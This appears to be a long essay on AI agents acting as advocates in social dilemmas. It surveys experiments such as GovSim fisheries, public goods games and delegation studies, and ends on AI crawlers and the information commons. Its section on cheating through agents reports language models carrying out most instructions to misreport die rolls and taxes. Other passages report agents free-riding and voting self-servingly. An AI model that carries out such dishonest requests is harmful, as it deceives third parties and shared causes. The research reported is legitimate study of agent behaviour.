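A team reasoner also needs to know who "we" are. In the game with 100 people, if she counts everyone and wants the highest total, she should give everything even if nobody else gives, in which case she would end with half a unit. If she counts only the people who reason as she does, she should give only when there are at least 21 of them, the size of the stable contract described earlier. Nishimura mentions a Kantian counterpart that applies the rule only among a coalition's members. Bacharach's team reasoner can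 allow for the chance that others won't reason as a team, and Sugden's needs some assurance that they will.

### When others exploit the rule

In the two-person economy, suppose person 1 gives her Kantian contribution of 2 units and person 2 does what is best for herself. Person 2 then gives 1 unit instead of 3 and gets 6.30. Person 1 gets 3.20, which is 2 less than in the Nash equilibrium.

In the game with 100 people, a simple Kantian gives all 10 of her units whatever the others do. With 70 followers, each follower ends with 35 units, as before. But with only 10 followers, each ends with 5 units, half of what she started with.

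Followers could do better than exploiters if they mostly met one another. Suppose many groups of 100 play the game. Following the rule costs a person 9.5, and each additional follower in her group is worth 0.5 to her. She therefore does better than an exploiter only if the followers among her 99 groupmates outnumber those among the exploiter's by more than 19.

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull connect this kind of matching to the evolution of morality. Their partly moral agent puts some weight on her own payoff and the rest, her moral weight, on what she would get if others acted as she does. In the game with 100 people, she gives everything if her moral weight is above about 19%, the same threshold as for matching. They find that evolution favours agents whose moral weight equals the tendency of similar agents to meet.

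Advocates could seek out similar agents for a joint business venture. But the residents of a river valley can't choose their neighbours, so matching helps least where nobody can exclude free riders. Exploiters would also have a reason to pretend to be followers.

The philosopher David Gauthier proposed a more guarded agent, the constrained maximizer. She cooperates with people she expects to cooperate too, and otherwise looks after herself. In the first prisoner's dilemma above, mutual defection gives her 1, and cooperating gives her more than that on average if the other person is more than 50% likely to cooperate. FairBot, the program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will, is close to a constrained maximizer. Software that can inspect other software may be better than people at predicting who will cooperate. But a constrained maximizer still has to decide what to do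 about a public good when 70 people are willing to pay and 30 are not.

### Language models and a shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested universalization on language models in a simulation called GovSim. Five agents, all running the same model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fish population collapses. Starting from a full lake, each agent can safely catch 10 tons a month, or 120 over the year. If each takes 20 in the first month, nothing is left. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for a pasture and a polluted river.

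Most of the 15 models failed quickly, many of them emptying the resource in the first month or two. The best, GPT-4o, kept it going for all 12 months in 53% of its runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47% and GPT-4 Turbo with 40%. When Piatti and colleagues prevented the better models from talking, overuse rose by about 22%. Adding a newcomer that cared only about its own profit cut GPT-4o's success rate from 53% to 33% and the average catch by almost half.

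They then added a sentence to each agent's memory that gave the sustainable limit and said the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than that. On average, the agents survived four months longer and each caught 29 more units.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the lake version with three runs per model:

| Model | Average months survived without the sentence | With the sentence |
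|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 |

The sentence made a large difference to several models, but the DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o agents survived without it. It still raised the GPT-4o agents' average catch from 71 to 116 tons, because they had been fishing too little.

It is less clear that moral reasoning caused the improvement, since the sentence also gave the agents the right number. Silverio (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, concludes that the number caused most of the improvement. Prompts with explicit figures consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. *Theory of Scene* (2026) omits the sentence from its version of GovSim because including it would give the agents reasoning they are supposed to do themselves.

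The lake also differs from the game with 100 people. Each fish one agent catches is unavailable to the others, and even an agent that cares only about its own catch over the year loses if the lake collapses. An agent that takes 20 tons in the first month may not have worked out that this would hurt its own catch. Piatti and colleagues found that models that could choose a sustainable catch in a separate test also survived much longer in the simulation. Their results therefore show that a hint can correct short-sightedness, but not that it would persuade a competent advocate to accept a loss for its principal.

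Curvo and colleagues also mixed models. One GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents overfished at first, then cut back after the others objected, and the lake lasted the full year. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake lasted the year in only one of three runs. With three, it collapsed in the first month, before anyone could object. Restrained agents can therefore influence a few others, but only if the resource survives long enough for them to object.

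Newer models have not fully solved the problem. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, though not the strongest available by then. Each agent also needed 7 units a round to survive. Even with plenty of fish, the community lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving in only 52.5% of runs. This rose to 75% when the agents could write and vote on binding laws, but the increase was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. When the lake's capacity fell until it could barely support all five agents, the figure was 5% with or without laws.

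### Can a principal agree to this?

Roemer doesn't intend Kantian reasoning for true one-off games between strangers. He thinks it needs a desire to cooperate, an understanding of the rule and trust that others will follow it too. An advocate could explain the rule to its principal and check the other advocates' code to see whether she can trust them to follow it, but the desire to cooperate has to come from her.

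Her advocate should therefore tell her how much she is likely to lose by following the rule. Someone who agrees to give unconditionally in the game with 100 people is making a donation. She can reasonably agree if she cares enough about the others or thinks free riding is wrong. But an advocate shouldn't assume either, since more than half of the participants in Levine and colleagues' study accepted John's use of the hook no matter how many others wanted it.

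Agreement is easier before she knows her position, as with the bridge that some people cross more often than others. If she has an equal chance of being person 1 or person 2, she expects a utility of 5.02 under the Kantian rule and 4.75 in the Nash equilibrium. She could therefore sign up even if she only cares about her own payoff, though she may want to leave once she finds out that she is person 1.

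### Advocates that run on the same model

If many advocates run on copies of the same model, they may reason the same way and make the same choice. An advocate might then treat its own decision as evidence of what the others will do. In the 100-person game, if it judges that each of the other 99 is more than 19 percentage points more likely to give when it gives than when it doesn't, it will expect giving to leave its principal better off.

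Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to give. Evidential decision theorists accept it, because an advocate that gives can expect the other copies to give too. Causal decision theorists reply that its choice doesn't affect the other copies, so whatever they do, its principal would have had 9.5 more if it had given nothing.

However, agents that behave alike don't necessarily cooperate. When Curvo and colleagues ran their lake simulation without the added sentence, five agents running GPT-4o-mini each took exactly 20 tons in the first month, which destroyed the fishery. Shared weights can help only if the agents recognise the link between their choices and respond to it.

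The link between the advocates' choices is also weaker than it looks, because advocates on the same model work for different principals. Suppose 99 advocates give because they expect their copies to do the same. The last principal can instruct her advocate to give nothing and end with 59.5. She isn't a copy of the other principals, so her instruction is little evidence of what they will do. The principals' choices would be more closely linked if most of them never changed the default settings, but then the developer would be deciding for them.

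## How language-model agents behave in public goods experiments

In the game with 100 people, an advocate that understands its principal's interests gives nothing. Researchers have put language models into many similar games, and most of the models contribute more than this prediction. But some of them stop contributing when told in a single sentence that only their own payoff matters.

### Do better reasoners free-ride more?

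*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares conventional language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In each game, seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund. The researchers multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among all seven agents. An agent got back about 0.23 tokens for each token it gave, so it lost about 15.4 tokens by giving all 20.

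At the start of each round, agents also chose between two groups with separate funds. Members of only one group could reward or punish one another after seeing the contributions. The prompts included the rules and recent results but no goal, and the agents couldn't talk to one another.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Decisions to give 5 or less | Choices of the group with sanctions |
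|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

Every reasoning model gave less on average than every conventional one. People in an earlier experiment with the same design gave 18.3. One o1-mini agent explained that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", the same argument as in the game with 100 people.

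Reasoning itself may not be the cause. The conventional and reasoning models also differ in their training, and o3-mini gave more at higher reasoning settings, though the highest setting had only one run.

Comparing a model with itself is more convincing. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had seven models play four repeated games with and without writing out their reasoning first. Written reasoning generally made cooperation more fragile. The most extreme case was Llama-3.3-70B, which in one game cooperated all the time without written reasoning and only 6.9% of the time with it. In the other three games, the same model cooperated all the time even with written reasoning, so the effect depends heavily on the game.

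### Who pays for punishment?

Punishment could give even a selfish agent a reason to contribute. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, each punishment costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3. Suppose six agents give 20 tokens each and the seventh gives nothing. Six punishments cost the free rider 18 tokens, more than the 15.4 it saved by not contributing. If it gives 20 tokens in the next round, each of the other six gains about 4.6 tokens from that contribution.

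However, an agent that carries out all six punishments itself spends 6 tokens to gain 4.6 in the next round, while the other five gain the same amount without spending anything. The punisher makes a net gain if the free rider keeps contributing for at least two rounds, but it would gain more if another agent did the punishing. Economists call leaving the punishment to others second-order free riding, because punishing free riders is itself a public good.

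Every model rewarded more often than it punished, using at most 0.88 punishments per reward, while people in the earlier experiment used 1.66. A reward costs the giver 1 token and gives the recipient 1, so the group's total doesn't change. The group also has to keep paying rewards, whereas a believable threat of punishment costs nothing once everyone contributes. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt whether the models understand deterrence.

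Punishment can also leave agents worse off. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini punished almost as often as it rewarded, and its agents ended with an average of 37 tokens a round, compared with the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

### Agents told to look after themselves

These agents had no stated goal, so their contributions don't show what they would do for a principal who cared only about money. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using a game designed to study climate policy. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, all six lose everything with a probability that the researchers varied from 0 to 100%.

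An equal share of the target is 20 units. At zero risk, contributing it helps nobody. At 10% risk, a player who gives nothing keeps 36 units on average even if the pool falls short, while one who contributes an equal share keeps at most 20. At 90% risk, a player who gives nothing keeps only 4 units on average if the pool falls short, so a player whose share decides the outcome should contribute it.

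The standard prompt called the pool a "climate account" and stated no goal. Another version used neutral wording and told each agent that only its own final payoff mattered. The table gives the average total that each agent contributed when all six ran on the same model:

| Model | Standard prompt, no risk | Own payoff only, no risk | Own payoff only, 10% risk | Own payoff only, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
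| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Under the standard prompt, four of the five models paid even when there was no loss to prevent. Neutral wording alone hardly changed this, but adding the sentence about the agent's own payoff sharply cut contributions by Claude, Gemini and Qwen. Claude and Gemini still paid about 20 units at 10% risk, which would cost a principal at least 16 units on average. A principal who badly feared losing everything might accept that. When the researchers separately asked Claude and Gemini which choice paid more on average, they mostly answered correctly.

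Only GPT-5.6 Luna came close to acting as a loyal advocate should, contributing little when the risk was low and an equal share when it was high. It also free-rode the most when five programmed partners gave enough to make the target safe, contributing 4.5 units, less than any other model. This fits the prediction that agents free-ride more as they get better at following their principals' incentives, but one model is a small sample.

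Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of them, only 11 of 30 groups did. Qwen usually contributed 2 units a round and then nothing in the last round, which left the pool just short. An assurance contract that needs every pledge would have the same weakness, so an organiser might do better to seek slightly more than the amount needed.

### Larger groups and users who switch

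People would probably choose advocates partly by results. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated what might happen if they did. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for either collective or selfish strategies, using words such as "altruistic" and "self-interested". Each model wrote its strategies in words and then turned them into code.

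In one public goods game, each player received 1 unit in each of 20 rounds and could keep it or contribute it. The researchers doubled the contributions and split them equally. Players saw only how many others had contributed in the previous round.

The choice of word made a large difference. Across every possible history of a short four-player game, Claude's collective strategies contributed 68% of the time and its selfish ones 8%. The figures were 67% and 9% for GPT, and 39% and 14% for Gemini. Groups of selfish Gemini strategies still did fairly well, because these strategies often start by contributing. Groups made up mostly of selfish GPT strategies did almost as badly as possible.

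Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who sometimes copied the model and attitude of someone who had earned more. When agents played in groups of four, 40% of users ended up with collective strategies, and the population achieved 65% of the possible gain. In groups of 64, these figures were 11% and 4%.

Group size matters because a contributor gets back 0.5 units for each unit contributed in a group of four, but only 0.03 in a group of 64. A group of four also sometimes consists entirely of collective agents, who then earn enough for others to copy them. A group of 64 almost never consists entirely of collective agents.

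Huynh and colleagues got a more hopeful result from a similar simulation. When 30 agents met in random groups of six and the risk was moderate or high, imitation favoured Gemini, which pays an equal share. When the whole population was one group of six, imitation favoured Qwen, which gives less, because the agent that gives least always earns the most in its group.

These results are compatible with those of Willis and colleagues. Contributors are often pivotal in a group of six, where one missing share can make the pool fail and hurt the agent that withheld it, but they rarely are in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also tested a game in which half the group had to contribute, and groups of 64 did much worse than groups of four.

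### Long memories and good examples

Repeated play should make cooperation easier. Liu and colleagues told their agents to aim for long-term rewards and said that another round would very probably follow each one, with a 99% chance in the main setting. Games lasted up to 500 rounds. In the three-player public goods game, agents with no record of past rounds mostly gave nothing, but most models cooperated much more when they had a record of the last two rounds.

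Agents often cooperated less when they could see more past rounds. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 75% of the time when it could see two past rounds, but only 4% of the time when it could see 80. Llama-4-Scout's cooperation rate fell from 83% to 46%, while Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B stayed close to 100%. Across all four games, cooperation declined in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game.

Cooperation probably breaks down because old betrayals stay in the record and prompt new ones. In a related two-player game, Liu and colleagues kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented cooperative ones, and cooperation largely recovered. When another round is almost certain, agents that want long-term rewards can do better by keeping cooperation going, so this breakdown differs from the rational free riding in the game with 100 people. An advocate that remembered every betrayal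 might therefore serve its principal badly.

A few reliable contributors can keep contributions from falling. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, put ten agents in each game for ten rounds. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Each started with 10 tokens and chose what share of its current wealth to put into a fund, which the researchers tripled and divided equally. In games with no intervention, contributions typically started at about 55% of wealth and fell by about 3 percentage points a round. Adding one "anchor", a program that always gave everything, almost stopped the decline. With two anchors, contributions rose slightly. Publishing each agent's contribution had about the same effect as one anchor.

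The other agents did not become more generous. With two anchors present, they gave less relative to what they expected from the group. When Hu and colleagues moved them to a single game with nine strangers, most went back to acting in their own interest.

Someone also has to cover the anchor's losses. If nine agents give half their tokens in the first round and the anchor gives all 10, the others end the round with 21.5 tokens each and the anchor with 16.5, compared with the 20 it would have had by giving half. A loyal advocate should accept that loss only if its example raises later contributions enough to make up for it. A charity or a town council might be a more natural sponsor.

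### Laws, contracts and mediators

In Rehm's simulated fishery, five agents could pass laws that bound all of them, including those who had voted against, so the arrangement was closer to local government than to a voluntary contract. The agents passed 531 of 2,171 proposals. They approved about a third of the proposed catch limits, but only 1.6% of proposals to expel an agent named on the ballot.

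Agents also voted in their own interest. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposals 85% of the time when they would expel someone else and 3% when they would expel the agent itself. Votes also depended on how the ballot presented a law. Agents approved the same expulsion law 8% of the time when the ballot showed who would be expelled immediately, and 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis.

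When the lake could no longer feed everyone, the agents with laws completed all 12 rounds without anyone starving in only 2.5% of runs. Longer reasoning raised this to 27.5%, because agents proposed and passed more expulsions. A treasury of 100 units had the same effect on survival, but mostly by letting agents share food and keep all five members. Reasoning lowered contributions in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, but it can help a group that can make binding decisions, though members who are expelled may be worse off.

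In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) compared eight sets of rules, including communication alone, reputation scores, contracts, fines and mediation. In their market, 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 traded three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could make one of the goods at a cost of 1 per unit and gained 3 from each unit it consumed of the other two. An agent could also take a partner's goods without delivering its own. Ng and Shen told each agent in its prompt that it had no loyalty to the others and should maximise only its own total.

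Mediation worked best. It let two traders hand their deal to a neutral program, which carried it out under rules the agents had voted on. Ng and Shen then added hostile agents and kept improving the hostile agents' instructions, but the strongest attack reduced the honest agents' gains by only 13.3%.

Ng and Shen also describe CoopEval, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues (2026), which tested six families of models in four social dilemmas. All the models defected when no mechanism supported cooperation. Contracts and mediation helped most, ahead of repeated play and reputation.

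These results support Krier's confidence in contracts that both parties have agreed to. But trading private goods is easier than paying for a public good, since a cheated trader can refuse to deal with the cheat again and outsiders get nothing from a deal between two others. The closest thing to a public good in Ng and Shen's market is a warning about a cheat, which helps everyone but exposes the sender to retaliation.

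Exclusion can be just as effective in a group. Ng and Shen cite work by Fu and colleagues (2025), who raised cooperation in public goods games from 19% to 85% with a reputation system that let agents cut ties with free riders, in effect turning the public good into a club good.

### What these games measure

Small changes in wording can affect agents' behavior as much as the incentives do. After Huynh and colleagues deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen's average contribution rose from 18 to 35 units. Another rewording lowered Grok's average from 35 to 21. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues described their game as a community project, o1-mini's free-riding rate fell from 69% to 46%, although they ran this version only once.

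The models may also be repeating material from their training data. Public goods games appear in many papers and textbooks, and some of the prompts named the game. In Willis and colleagues' study, the text of one of Gemini's selfish strategies described it as inspired by "win-stay, lose-shift", a well-known rule from game theory. A model can recognise the game's structure even when the prompt doesn't name it. A decision about funding a flood wall, with an uncertain budget and a long email history, would be harder to match to a textbook example.

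The results may also soon be out of date. The models in *Corrupted by Reasoning* were available by early 2025, and most of the 2026 studies used small or inexpensive models because they needed thousands of decisions. If GPT-5.6 Luna is representative, stronger models may follow their instructions about self-interest more closely, and current contribution rates would then overestimate how much future agents contribute.

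However, the agents in most of these games couldn't negotiate or sign agreements, which is what advocates are supposed to add. The exceptions are Rehm's fishery and Ng and Shen's market. The other games show how agents behave when no contract is available, but provide little evidence about whether agents could write one that enough principals would join.

The most relevant evidence about loyal advocates comes from agents instructed to pursue their own payoff, as in the work of Huynh, Willis, Liu, Ng and their colleagues. These agents resemble advocates for principals who care only about money. Agents given no goal show what an advocate might do if its user never changed the default settings. Their generosity isn't evidence of loyalty, because nobody told them whom to serve.

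Few people are as simple as either kind of agent. Hanna, for example, votes for flood spending but might not want to pledge money herself. None of these experiments had an agent represent someone like her. Willis and colleagues' collective strategies come closest, but they were based only on an adjective such as "benevolent". A better test would give each agent a real person's budget, messages and voting record, and separately ask that person how much she would want to contribute. Researchers could then measure how closely the agent's contribution matched her answer, whether or not it was generous.

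## How delegating to machines changes human cooperation

Experiments suggest that having an advocate might change what a person wants. People who act through software sometimes contribute more to a group than people who act for themselves, but they can also be more willing to cheat. Comparing an advocate's contribution with what its principal wants assumes that delegating doesn't change what she wants.

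### Planning ahead

In the collective-risk game from the previous section, six players have ten rounds to fill a shared pool. A player who decides round by round may see in round four that another player has given nothing, feel cheated and stop contributing. If she has to program an agent beforehand, she thinks about all ten rounds at once. She can still tell the agent to stop if others don't contribute, but she makes that decision before anyone has made her feel cheated. If she can't change the program later, she also can't give in to temptation halfway through.

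In an early test, reported in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), de Melo, Marsella and Gratch found that people programmed autonomous vehicles to cooperate more than they would have if driving themselves. The study put 1,225 volunteers through a computerised social dilemma, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). De Melo and colleagues think selfish short-term rewards are less noticeable to someone writing a program, and they report evidence that the effect extends beyond vehicles.

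The result surprised the team because research on human intermediaries had led them to expect more selfishness, Gratch explains in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) describes one experiment with human intermediaries, in which people who had someone else divide money for them tended to choose whoever gave away the least.

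The machine itself may have little effect on fairness. In another of de Melo's studies, people behaved more fairly when they acted through machines, but they were just as fair when they stated in advance what they would do in each situation. A questionnaire about those choices might therefore promote fairness as well as an advocate does.

### Agents and a shared target

Fernández Domingos and colleagues ran their own experiment with the collective-risk game, with a 90% risk of loss for groups that missed the target.

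| Who played | Number of groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 67% |
| Six agents that people had chosen from a list | 15 | 87% |
| Six agents that people had programmed | 8 | 88% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 69% |

Participants chose from a list of five agents, each identified only by a letter and a description. One agent always gave 0 units a round, one always gave 2 and one always gave 4. The fourth gave only if the others had given their share or less in the previous round, and the fifth only if they had given their share or more. People chose the agent that always gave 4 more often than a model based on human play had predicted, and the agent that always gave 0 less often than predicted. An earlier version of the study, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), reports that most participants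 said they wanted to give the group the best chance of success.

The samples are small, with 12 groups of people and 23 groups of agents. If delegation had no effect, a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, would still appear about one time in six.

*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result from 460 people. Each group had four members with 40 units each, a target of 80 and a 50% risk of loss. When players could give any whole number of units from 0 to 4 each round, 91% of the groups without agents reached the target, but only about half of the groups with agents did. When players could give only 0, 2 or 4, success rates did not differ significantly.

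On average, the agents' groups came close to the target or exceeded it, but the totals varied widely, and nobody could cover a small shortfall in the last round. Narrowly missing the target leaves members worse off than if nobody had given anything. If a group stops at 78, each member has given 19.5 units and ends with 10.25 on average, instead of 20.

Delegation may still help groups recover from failure. Terrucha and colleagues added an unannounced second game and let participants with agents reprogram them. Among these participants, those whose groups had failed the first game raised their contributions far more than those whose groups had succeeded. Without agents, groups that had failed gave less in the second game than groups that had succeeded, though this comparison included only seven failed groups.

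An advocate that runs on a language model could track the total and make up a shortfall, which would solve the problem of precision. But it may also react badly to how others behave. Liu and colleagues found that many language models cooperated less when given a long record of past betrayals.

Some people will have no advocate, and they may distrust those who do. In Fernández Domingos and colleagues' mixed groups that missed the target, 80% of the people thought that humans had contributed more than the agents, though the agents had contributed very slightly more. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* calls people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with one another the "machine penalty". It finds that language-model agents can overcome the penalty by acting fairly, but not by acting selfishly or altruistically.

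### Cheating through an agent

Most people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, so they find lying unpleasant even when they benefit from it. Delegation can make lying less unpleasant because people can ask an agent for a good result without saying how to get it. They never have to state the lie themselves, and they can tell themselves they didn't ask for one.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with dice. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. The true total was 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the others instructed a simple program in one of three ways:

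| How participants made the reports | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the program which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The results were almost the same in a second experiment, where people could choose whether to delegate. But the dial may exaggerate the effect. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured how much the reports exceeded the real rolls, and when they changed the labels on the dial. That makes carelessness a less likely explanation, but doesn't rule it out.

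People will probably give their advocates instructions in ordinary language. When 390 people wrote such instructions for the die-roll task, about 25% said they had asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as when people set explicit rules. Independent raters put the figure at 40%, mainly because they read more of the instructions as requests for partial cheating. People asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked other people to.

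In another experiment, participants earned money and had a human or machine agent report their income, with a 35% tax going to the Red Cross. This setup is closer to a public good, since each person's tax supports a shared cause. On average, participants wanted a human agent to declare 85.0% of their income and a machine to declare 82.9%.

The agents differed much more. Human agents carried out about 25–40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95% of these requests in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Of every 100 people who wrote instructions for the die rolls, about 15 asked their agent to cheat as much as possible. Human agents would carry out perhaps 4 to 6 of those requests, and the models about 14.

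Köbis and colleagues used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. These models are now old, so the exact rates may no longer hold. A general reminder about fairness had little effect on most of them. A sentence at the end of each request that explicitly forbade misreporting the dice worked best, but someone would have to write one for every kind of task.

### Advice, coaching or full delegation

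An advocate can also suggest an action and let its principal decide. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a game where groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Each of the 243 participants played three games, with a different kind of help available in each. An advisor proposed an action that the player could change, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate acted for the player, who couldn't veto its decision. Players could ignore the help on any turn.

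When asked which kind of help they would like in future, 44% of participants chose the advisor, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none. Yet groups did best with access to the delegate, which raised their share of the possible gain by 8 percentage points, from about 54% without any help. The advisor and the coach made no clear difference.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to a "human filter". Players changed 29% of the offers they requested from the advisor. When they changed the size of a trade, they usually made it smaller. Only about 31% revised an offer after hearing from the coach. The delegate's offers reached the other players unchanged.

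The evidence for this gain is weak, however. The gain is not statistically significant after correcting for the three kinds of help tested (p = 0.10), and the groups without help came from an earlier study. Players with an advisor or coach also lost about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn waiting for the model. Groups with a delegate did slightly better than simulated groups made up entirely of agents, even though players used the delegate for only about half of their proposals, which suggests that luck may have played a part.

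Players who made all their own proposals in games with the delegate earned 22% more than players in the groups without help, though this difference was also not significant after correction. They may have benefited from other people's delegates without using one, or better bargainers may have preferred to play for themselves.

### Why cooperation rises and honesty falls

People who plan ahead find different incentives in these experiments. In the collective-risk game with a 90% risk, even a selfish player has a reason to contribute if her share could decide the outcome, while in the die-roll task, honesty costs 25 cents.

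How generous or honest people's agents are seems to depend more on the task than on whether people choose an agent or program one. When people chose an agent for the collective-risk game, many picked a generous one. When Köbis and colleagues showed people agents' past reports in the die-roll task and let them choose one, people preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest one if it was a machine. People also programmed cooperative agents for the collective-risk game, but Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite studies of negotiation and trading in which people designed agents that were more selfish than people usually are when they bargain directly.

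The vehicle experiments fit this explanation less well, because the drivers' own interests conflicted with those of the group. De Melo suggests that people may rely more on social norms when they write a program. But planning ahead can't be enough by itself, because participants who told the program what to report for each possible roll also decided in advance, and they were less honest than those who reported the rolls themselves.

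The interface then affects how far people go, because a dial lets them avoid stating what they want, which exact rules force them to do. None of these experiments varied both the task and the interface, so this account is still a guess. A researcher could test it by having some players of the collective-risk game program each response while others set a dial from "protect the group" to "keep my money".

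### What a loyal advocate passes on

A faithful advocate carries out its principal's request, even if she would have behaved better without an advocate. In the courtyard lamp example, Ana could save money by claiming that the lamp is worth only $21 to her when it is worth $50. She might be ashamed to tell her neighbours this, or even to type it as an instruction. But if her advocate only asks how important it is to save money, she can set a slider to "very" without thinking about the lie. If it asked whether it may report less than $50, she would have to decide explicitly whether to lie. Köbis and colleagues' results suggest that more people would then be honest, though perhaps a quarter still would not.

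The benefits of planning ahead may also be hard to keep. Most people in these experiments wanted to stay in control. In Köbis and colleagues' study, 74% of those who had tried both kinds of agent said they would rather do the task themselves next time. Zhu and colleagues suggest a "veto window", in which the agent announces what it will do and goes ahead unless its principal objects. This could work well for trades, but with a public good, the delay would also give a principal time to see whether others had already pledged enough, and to withdraw if they had.

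People who delegate may also stop checking what their agents produce. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) models how this could become a prisoner's dilemma. Delegating without much checking can make sense for each person, but if everyone does it, the quality of the information they share declines.

Verifying the advocates' work can be a public good too. Suppose ten neighbours rely on a flood-risk estimate to which each of their advocates has contributed one part. Checking a part takes an hour, which each neighbour values at €20, and prevents an error that would cost each of the ten €5. Each check gains the group €50 but gains the person who does it only €5, so nobody checks. Each neighbour saves €20 worth of time but loses €50 from errors in the ten unchecked parts. A loyal advocate that does what its principal asks won't check unless she asks it to. Hila argues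 that communication and institutional norms can help by committing individuals to a higher standard. For example, a residents' association could refuse to use the estimate until each member had checked one part.

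## AI crawlers and the information commons

Volunteers write Wikipedia, and programmers answer one another's questions on the forum Stack Overflow. Both sites are public goods that anyone can read for free. AI companies copy this material with crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically, and use it to train models and answer questions. People who get their answer from an AI system may never visit the site it came from, where they would see its adverts or its appeals for donors and volunteers.

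The worry is that open sites will then have less money and fewer contributors, and will publish less for people and AI systems to use. The evidence is much better for some steps of this loop than for others:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Crawlers make open sites more expensive to run | Measured at Wikipedia |
| AI answers reduce visits to the sites they draw on | Measured, including in a randomised experiment |
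| Fewer visits reduce advertising income | Reported by some publishers, but with several possible causes |
| Fewer visits reduce donations and volunteering | Mostly conjecture |
| People ask and answer fewer questions in public | Measured on Stack Overflow |
| The world ends up with less shared knowledge | Conjecture |

### What crawlers cost

Copying an article leaves it available to everyone else, but it uses server capacity. In *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, Petrillo and Müller explain why crawlers are expensive for the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia. The Foundation keeps copies of popular pages in caches close to readers. People mostly read popular pages, so the caches can handle most of their requests. Crawlers also download obscure pages, which often have to come from the main data centres. Bots therefore accounted for 65% of the most expensive traffic, although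 they made only 35% of page views.

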